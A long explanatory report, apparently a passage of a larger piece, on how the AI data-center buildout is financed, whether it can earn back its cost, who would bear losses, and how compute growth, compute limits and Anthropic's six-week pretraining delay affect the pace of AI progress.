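Amazon, Alphabet and Meta borrowed $204 billion of this, equal to about 28% of the capital spending that they and Microsoft plan for the year.

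Many other companies are borrowing for AI, including data center developers and neoclouds. The Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such borrowing rose from less than 6% of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Rating agencies consider investment-grade bonds relatively safe.

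Another market estimate puts AI borrowing in 2026 at $599 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that this estimate and the Fed's $680 billion total cover different deals. The Fed includes some privately sold bonds but leaves out one common type of private placement. It also does not fully count private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), so the true amount is probably higher.

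The largest companies' debts are still modest relative to their earnings. Brill finds that hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) has risen by $323 billion. EBITDA makes these companies' finances look stronger because it excludes depreciation, which is how the cost of worn-out servers enters their accounts.

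Oracle is in a weaker position. In July, The Stack described its debt as close to junk status (below investment grade), and Brill reports that investors have demanded a higher return on it. Investors have also become choosier about AI projects, and many want faster repayment, stronger lease terms and buildings that are already finished. The wider market has stayed calm so far, with investment-grade companies paying a little under 0.8 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. Brill's firm is holding back money in the hope of better terms later, so he has some reason to expect borrowing to become more expensive.

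### Promises that don't count as debt

A hyperscaler can also have someone else borrow the money. It signs a long lease on a data center that a developer hasn't built yet, and the developer uses the lease to get a loan. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until it can use the building. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that a rising share of AI investment relies on long-term debt and complex arrangements of this kind.

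The Fed added up these promises at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and more than $2 trillion of other contracts and guarantees. The contracts include take-or-pay agreements, which require a customer to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. By comparison, the seven companies' recorded debt is about $800 billion.

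The $3 trillion overstates what the companies would lose in a downturn. It includes payments due many years from now at full value, and most of the payments buy something useful, such as chips or floor space. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%. Most of the rest was the seven companies' own leases and orders, which they would have to honor even if demand for AI fell.

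The European Central Bank (ECB) reached a higher total of more than $4 trillion, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The ECB used different methods and included one more company, Anthropic, whose commitments of roughly $800 billion could account for much of the difference.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

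Chipmakers sometimes help their customers pay. Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which use its chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $8 billion of sales that its own investment paid for. The developer may have a real use for the chips, but the sale is weaker evidence of demand than one to a customer spending its own income.

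The ECB calls this circular financing and warns that it inflates the expected revenue of both companies. It can also raise reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon record gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, even though no customer has paid them anything.

Suppliers can also help finance the spending without investing. EconoTimes reports that GPU makers sometimes guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer uses as loan collateral. If the customer defaults and the chips sell for less than guaranteed, the chipmaker covers the difference. Nvidia has made a different kind of guarantee, of up to $105 billion, for a data center campus in Ohio. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Nvidia would pay only if certain tenants became insolvent or failed to pay, and that the maximum shrinks over 20 years.

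Such a guarantee could hurt Nvidia just when its own sales are falling, because tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak.

### From bond investors to a data center in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion data center shows how several of these methods work together. In October 2025 Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to build it for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The money moves in five steps:

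1. Bond investors lend to the venture. The bonds had an A+ rating, which is well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58%.
2. The venture pays contractors for the buildings, power supply and cooling.
3. Meta leases the finished buildings.
4. Meta buys the servers itself and installs them.
5. Meta's rent goes to the venture, which uses it to pay the bondholders.

The debt appears in the venture's accounts instead of Meta's. If the venture borrowed the whole $27 billion at 6.58%, it would owe about $1.8 billion a year in interest. Meta's rent would have to cover that interest and eventually the principal.

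When it announced the deal, Meta said its first lease would run for only four years, with options to extend. A lease that short would be poor backing for such long-term bonds, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's residual value for the first 16 years. If it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to make up the difference. Meta can therefore move out early, but it keeps much of the risk that nobody else will want the site.

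Gartner's forecast would include the servers in step 4 but none of the $27 billion spent on the site. Lenders' willingness to finance buildings still matters for the forecast, because Meta has little reason to buy servers it can't house.

### Gartner's $8.5 trillion test

In October 2026, about a month before its AI forecast, Gartner estimated how much revenue the AI infrastructure would have to produce. The main figures come from Gibson (2026), *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, and the shortfall is calculated from them.

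| | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI providers' infrastructure spending in 2026 | nearly $1 trillion |
| Further spending in 2027–2030 | $6 trillion |
| Revenue that data center owners need through 2030 | $8.5 trillion |
| AI revenue attributable to their data centers | at most $3.6 trillion |
| Shortfall | at least $4.9 trillion |
| Spending exposed to impairment by the end of 2030 | more than $3.5 trillion |
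| Asset value exposed to write-downs through 2032 | more than $4 trillion |

The $8.5 trillion covers capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on the money invested, which Gartner assumes is the minimum investors would want. If providers keep spending as planned, Gartner doesn't expect them to reach that return before the end of 2032.

Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, adds that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Adding 12% to that gives $8.4 trillion, close to the $8.5 trillion. Gartner may therefore have added the 12% return only once instead of every year, or it may not expect owners to recover all their spending by 2030, but the release doesn't include the calculation.

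The amount that could have to be written down is smaller than the shortfall because the shortfall includes profit that investors hoped to make. A server that earns a 5% return instead of 12% disappoints investors, but its owner doesn't have to write it down. Subtracting $3.6 trillion of revenue from $7.5 trillion of spending leaves $3.9 trillion, roughly in line with Gartner's "more than $3.5 trillion".

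Hong also reports that AI software, services and consumer products will bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030, and that no more than 30% of this would count toward the investment. That appears to contradict the $3.6 trillion, since 30% of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion. The $4.4 trillion is most likely revenue for 2030 alone. Gartner's November forecast puts AI spending outside infrastructure at $2.8 trillion for 2026 and 2027 combined, so a running total would pass $4.4 trillion in 2028.

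If that spending grew steadily from $1.65 trillion in 2027 to $4.4 trillion in 2030, it would total about $12.7 trillion from 2026 through 2030. Thirty percent of that is $3.8 trillion, close to Gartner's limit.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The result depends heavily on the 30% share. If data center owners received half of the $12.7 trillion instead, they would earn $6.4 trillion, and they would need about 67% to reach $8.5 trillion.

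It makes sense that much of the AI market passes only a low share of its revenue to data centers. A consulting firm that helps a bank adopt AI, for example, passes little of its fee to the owners of servers. AI developers spend far more of their revenue on computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 were $6.8 billion and its revenue was $4.5 billion, so it paid for computing partly with investors' money. If AI developers take a larger part of the market than Gartner expects, more of the revenue could reach data centers, although investors will not cover the developers' losses forever.

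The 2030 deadline is also strict if Gartner expects owners to recover all their costs by then. Annual capital spending approaches $2 trillion in 2030, according to Hong, and servers bought that year would have earned income for only about six months on average by the end of it. A later deadline would give owners more time, but in Gartner's own scenario the value at risk still rises to more than $4 trillion by 2032.

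Even without the 12% return, owners would need about $7.5 trillion in revenue to recover their spending, more than twice what Gartner expects them to earn.

Finally, the warning applies only if providers keep spending at their current pace. They could avoid some of the losses by cutting back in 2028 or 2029, once they know more about demand.

That condition also explains how Gartner could publish the warning in October and a much higher spending forecast in November. The forecast covers what companies will buy, while the warning is about whether those purchases will earn back their cost. The two don't come from rival groups within the firm, since Lovelock co-wrote the research behind the warning, according to *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk* (Dina, 2026).

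Each company can have good reasons to invest even if the investments lose money overall. A provider could lose its place in a very large market by building too little, but may lose only some of its profits by building too much. Will Sommer, the analyst who led the work, said of the providers, "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." A full-stack company would supply everything from the computing to the finished AI product.

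### The neoclouds

Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, a figure that includes those bought by rivals as well as those that fail. Hyperscalers can cover AI losses with income from other businesses, while a neocloud depends on renting out its servers and often has large debts.

The prediction rests partly on Gartner's forecast that rented AI computing will grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Sommer says this growth is too slow for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current generation.

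Gartner's rental forecast may leave out much of what neoclouds earn. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would spend almost $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, nearly as much as Gartner expects from the whole market in 2026. Gartner may record large contracts with AI developers elsewhere or leave them out, so its forecast is weak evidence about how many neoclouds will survive. The neoclouds' debts and dependence on a few customers are better reasons to expect many of them to disappear.

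### One rack's payback

Whether a server pays for itself depends on its price, what it costs to run, how long it stays useful, how much of the time customers use it, and what they pay. Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 accelerators from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation costs about $9.1 million and that its electricity costs about $370,000 a year.

The other inputs here are assumptions. Customers rent the accelerators 80% of the time, and running costs total $1.2 million a year, including electricity, maintenance, staff and rent for the building. The owner's yearly income after running costs is then:

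72 accelerators × 8,760 hours × 0.80 × hourly price − $1.2 million

At a steady $8 per accelerator-hour, customers pay $4.04 million a year and the owner keeps $2.84 million, enough to recover the rack's price in 3.2 years. If customers use the rack only 60% of the time, recovering the price takes five years.

A steady price is an optimistic assumption, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The last two columns of the table are based on a rent for the rack that starts at $10 an hour and falls 23% a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of progress in chips.

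| Useful life | Profit, steady $8 | Annual return | Profit, $10 falling 23% a year | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −$0.6 million | −3% | −$0.8 million | −5% |
| 4 years | $2.2 million | 9% | $0.3 million | 2% |
| 5 years | $5.1 million | 17% | $0.9 million | 4% |
| 6 years | $7.9 million | 21% | $1.1 million | 5% |

At a steady rent, the rack has to last between four and five years for the owner to reach Gartner's 12%. If the rent falls, even six years isn't enough. The sixth year adds less than $0.2 million, because by then the rent barely covers the running costs.

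The starting rent matters more in that case. To earn 12%, the owner would need to charge about $10.90 an hour at first if the rack lasts six years and $12.30 if it lasts three. Halving the rack's life raises the starting rent needed by only 13%.

A Rubin rack could pay for itself quickly at the $10 to $12 an hour that SpaceX was charging in November for older Blackwell chips. But large customers usually negotiate lower rates, and rents on multi-year contracts had just fallen sharply. An owner who signed a long contract before rents fell is much better off than one looking for customers now, as long as the customer keeps paying.

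### Do servers last three years or six?

A company's reported profit depends heavily on how long it expects its servers to last, because that determines how much depreciation it records each year. A company that buys $100 billion of servers records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year if it expects them to last six years and $33.3 billion if it expects three, although its cash is the same in both cases.

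Big technology companies have mostly depreciated their servers over five to six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing faster development in AI, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half years.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of their equipment over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued mainly that Nvidia now releases new chips so often that older ones lose their value within two or three years. Burry had bet against AI stocks, so he stood to gain if investors agreed.

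The case that AI chips have a short useful life is strongest where power is scarce. Bernstein estimates that Rubin does 2.1 times as much computing as Blackwell with the same power, so an owner who can't get a larger grid connection may want to replace machines that still work.

However, old chips remain valuable as long as customers can't get enough new ones. GPU rental prices rose in early 2026, though they should have fallen if the chips were aging quickly. Owners can also move older servers to less demanding work, such as running small models. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site depreciates by $7.9 billion a year, which implies a life of about 4.7 years for the racks if the buildings and other equipment last 15 years.

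Four to five years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the chips' useful life, but the shortage of computing has hidden how quickly they would lose value in a normal market. If supply catches up with demand, servers could lose value all at once.

Suppose the owner of the rack in the example depreciates it over six years. After three years, its book value is $4.55 million. If rents have fallen 23% a year, the rack will earn only about $1.8 million more after running costs, and the owner would have to write off at least $2.7 million as an impairment.

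A hyperscaler might not have to record that loss. Under American accounting rules, companies test assets for write-downs in groups that earn money together, so a hyperscaler can group weak servers with profitable ones. A neocloud has fewer profitable businesses to group them with. Some of the $3.5 trillion could therefore prove a poor investment without ever being written down.

### The case that the spending will pay

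Cloud companies' signed contracts suggest that customers want the capacity. Software Strategies Blog reports Citi's estimate that the hyperscalers' combined contract backlog reached about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year. Oracle later reported a backlog of $664 billion. If cloud companies earn most of the $1.7 trillion by 2030, contracts signed by mid-2026 would supply almost half of the $3.6 trillion that Gartner treats as the limit.

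Revenue is also rising quickly. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue grew 82% in a year to $24.8 billion, according to the trade publication CFO Dive, although some of that came from ordinary cloud services. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand was still growing faster than the company's capacity. A provider in that position has few idle servers, which helps it earn back their cost. Alphabet's shares still fell about 7% after it raised its spending plans.

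Much of the backlog depends on a few AI developers. Anthropic's commitments and the $856 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on computing together roughly equal the hyperscalers' whole backlog. However, some of that money will go to other suppliers, and OpenAI's figure is a plan rather than signed contracts.

These amounts are far larger than the developers' sales. OpenAI reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Annualized revenue projects a recent month's or quarter's revenue over a full year. Both figures are old for companies growing this fast, and Anthropic's computing bill suggests that its revenue has risen steeply since. Even so, the two developers would have to increase their revenue many times over, or keep raising money from investors, to pay for everything they have planned.

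Gartner's measure of AI revenue may also miss some of the benefits. Meta uses AI to choose which ads to show, and Google uses it to answer searches. If better targeting raises a company's $200 billion of ad sales by 5%, the company earns another $10 billion a year, but it reports the money as advertising revenue. AI that helps employees write software or answer customers lowers costs and may produce no revenue.

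These gains could make the investment worthwhile for a company like Meta, but they are unlikely to cover the industry's $4.9 trillion shortfall. Spread over 2026 through 2030, that shortfall is about $980 billion a year. Covering it would take an extra $10 billion in annual ad sales at each of 98 companies.

The optimists' best argument is that AI revenue could grow much faster than Gartner expects, as server spending did in 2026. Between May and November, Gartner raised its 2027 forecast far more for infrastructure than for the rest of AI spending. If the infrastructure forecast was catching up with growth in AI use, forecasts for AI revenue may rise too. If they don't, the shortfall will be larger than Gartner calculated in October.

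### Who would bear the losses?

Central banks are paying closer attention now that so much of the money is borrowed. In its November report, the Fed estimated that the largest US banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in the construction. It still described the banking system as sound and resilient. The $1 trillion includes loans to some of the world's most profitable companies, and only a small part of it would be at risk in a moderate downturn.

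Nonbank lenders, including high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, hold most of the riskier debt. Their losses could reach pensioners and policyholders, and they publish less about their loans than banks do. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that Fed Governor Michael Barr said the companies' commitments had grown faster than their recorded debt and that complex deals make it harder to tell who would take the losses. Investors who can't tell may sell everything connected with AI, including the debt of healthy companies.

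Market participants have become more worried too. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts named AI among the main risks to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. The survey is small, and the answers covered AI-driven cyberattacks and high share prices as well as debt.

The ECB compared the boom with the years before 2008, when banks kept risky assets in separate companies outside their accounts. It warned that if AI earnings disappoint, the debt behind the data centers would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion.

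The 2008 crisis grew out of mortgages that many households couldn't pay. The largest borrowers for AI infrastructure are companies with very high earnings, which could repay most of their debt even if AI earned them less than they expect. Smaller developers and neoclouds couldn't, and they would be the first to default.

A sharp fall in investment could hurt the economy even without a banking crisis. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) finds that data centers could require investment equal to 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032. If companies cut that investment in half, they would directly reduce GDP by 1.8%, less the part they would have spent on imported equipment.

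The Fed also compared the boom with the telecoms investment of the 1990s. After that investment ended, later internet companies used the fiber-optic cable cheaply for many years. Data center buildings and grid connections could also be reused. But the servers, which make up most of the cost, would be out of date within a few years, so lenders holding them as collateral would have to sell them quickly.

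## What would this spending mean for the pace of AI progress?

The new servers would add to the computing power available for improving AI. The forecast spending would multiply the world's operating AI computing power by roughly 2.5 in 2027, close to its recent rate of growth. The effect on AI progress depends on how developers use that computing power and how much progress comes from better methods instead.

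### Three uses of computing power

A larger training run usually produces a more capable model, because the model can have more weights and learn from more data. Extra experiments help researchers find better methods, such as a way to get the same result with half the calculations. A finished model also often gives better answers when it has more computing power to reason for longer or try a problem several times.

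Spending on inference capacity directly buys only more or better answers. It also indirectly supports the development of new models, because customers' payments help fund later training runs and the AI agents that write code for researchers run on inference servers.

Owners can switch much of this capacity to other work, since most accelerators handle both training and inference. Reinforcement learning suits inference servers well, and small experiments need only a few accelerators at a time. Pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, is the hardest to move. Thousands of accelerators have to exchange results after every step, so they need very fast links and usually have to be close together, which servers scattered across many cities can't easily match. Switching also costs money, because a server that is training a model can't serve paying customers.

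### How much progress comes from computing power?

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much less computing a model needs to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, compares how much computing it took to train an older model and newer models with matching capabilities. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

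The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while training methods have become two to six times as efficient each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the efficiency gain at about 3.5-fold a year. The table shows how much of the growth in effective compute comes from computing power under each estimate. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the two factors multiply.

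| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 70% |
| 3.5× | 17.5× | 56% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% |

The true share could lie outside this range. The 95% confidence interval around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The table also treats methods and computing as separate, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that many gains from methods depend on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out why, they removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the computing. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 22-fold improvement over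 the LSTM, an older design, but the combined gain was about 8-fold.

They then trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computing in use by 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes matter more in larger training runs.

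If that is right, some of the progress that the table attributes to methods appears only when developers also use more computing. But the evidence is limited, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about 1/2,400 as many as a 70-billion-weight model, and the analysis doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind recent progress.

### If computing grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a slowdown would affect AI's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

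The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*C* is the computing used for training, *E* is the computing used for experiments, and *A* is the efficiency of the methods. *F* is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* reflects how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at *λ/β* times the growth rate of *E*. If companies keep the same split of computing between experiments and training, the growth rates of *A* and *C* are both proportional to the growth rate of total research and training computing. The growth rate of the time horizon is too if *F* is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount.

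Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are exponential, so computing that had quadrupled each year would only double, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would take 14 months to double.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share methods but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how developers had balanced model size and data. The gains leveled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

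If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 in the model. If AI must complete the tasks 80% of the time, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. The projections are from September 2025 and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so these dates are outdated.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) finds that computing power per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, while the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. If spending stopped growing, only the 1.5-fold improvement would remain, and by the same formula a seven-month doubling time would stretch to about 24 months. With Epoch AI's lower estimate of 30% a year for AI chips, the doubling time would be about 37 months.

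Growth could slow even if companies want to keep spending more. Epoch AI argues that larger amounts of computing take longer to obtain. A developer can reserve a small cluster within days, but buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes roughly half a year, and the largest data centers take longer to build.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that computing limits research but the supply of researchers does not. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only a little. Halving the growth of computing then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, because companies can add and improve these systems far faster than they can hire people.

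### Faster progress in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In the model above, computing would have to grow at almost twice its earlier rate to explain this acceleration. Epoch AI's figures show no such jump in the world's AI computing since 2024. A leading developer can expand its computing faster than the world as a whole, but something other than computing growth probably explains much of the acceleration.

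AI may itself be speeding up progress by contributing to research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). AI's share alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

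In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power holds back research. He still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later, especially if many new methods work only at larger scales.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent did the programming every time. Each attempt could use one H100 accelerator for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

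The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model that is twice as efficient reaches the same score in half the accelerator time. The models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

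Neither trend shows how much another $834 billion of infrastructure spending would add to AI progress. While METR's time horizons were rising, developers used more computing power, improved their methods and gave more research work to AI, so the trend doesn't show how much each change contributed. A clean test would compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power, at the scale of today's best models.

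TasteVal measures what a model gets out of a fixed computing budget, not what it would do with a larger one. Ten accelerators could run ten experiments at once, but the model couldn't use the results of nine to design the tenth. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a bigger cluster is therefore not a substitute for a longer run. More efficient research could lead a company to buy fewer accelerators for the same result, or to buy more because each one had become more useful.

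### Can governments limit computing power?

Some advocates of regulation see regulating computing power as a practical way to control the pace of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training. The two countries don't trust each other, so the proposal relies heavily on verification.

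The concentration of AI infrastructure helps their case, because a regulator would only have to watch a few makers of processors and memory. A gigawatt of servers is also much harder to hide than a new training method.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation could come before an international agreement. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, favors limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research over rules that block models above a certain level of ability.

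It is easier to count servers than to check how they are used. A satellite image can show a data center's cooling equipment, but not whether its accelerators are being used to train a model or to serve customers. A fixed limit on the computing used in training runs would also weaken over time. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, then after two years the same amount of computing would achieve what takes about 12 times as much today. The gain would be smaller if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best methods need ever larger scale.

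Some also argue that heavy spending makes a slowdown less likely. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies might all prefer to slow down together, but one that slows alone risks losing its place to rivals. Debt adds to the pressure, since a company has to pay for its leases and take-or-pay contracts even if it trains fewer models.

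In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) goes further and argues against any pause. Wolajacy thinks that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably scare investors away for a long time. This prediction about markets has little evidence behind it, but a government worried about banks, pensions and economic growth could find it persuasive.

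If training were limited, however, a developer could still earn money from its servers by using them for inference, as long as customers want more computing than they can get. Slowing down would cost more if customers no longer wanted that capacity, or if investors had put in money because they expected much better models.

Companies have said they are open to slowing down together. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in summer 2026 that the industry might have to pace development. Anthropic has said that all the leading companies would have to take part in a pause and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't believe this was a genuine call to slow down.

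### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).

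In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the model dates milestones by the effective compute they require. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its methods kept improving. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks late uses methods about 16% more efficient. With effective compute growing 17.5-fold a year, that gain makes up for more than two and a half of the six weeks.

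This simple calculation doesn't reproduce the model's result, but other effects reduce the delay further. Anthropic can use the freed-up accelerators to run experiments or keep improving existing models, and its researchers can still use its current best AI to help with their work.

The same model gives much longer delays for another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company uses each new AI system for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. In the table, the figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest are Lifland's estimates.

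| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the lost time adds up. Even so, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and the project describes its own estimates as very uncertain.

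Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a company can give up much of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. If a rival is close behind, it may reach those capabilities first.

The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make the next model safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one company's careful practices push others to adopt them, because job candidates and customers notice. If rivals copied the delay, its effect could be larger than estimated. The effect could also be smaller if, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered, Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

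If servers arrived six weeks late across the whole industry, progress would probably slow by more than two or three days. Every company would have less computing than planned for experiments and AI researchers as well as for training.
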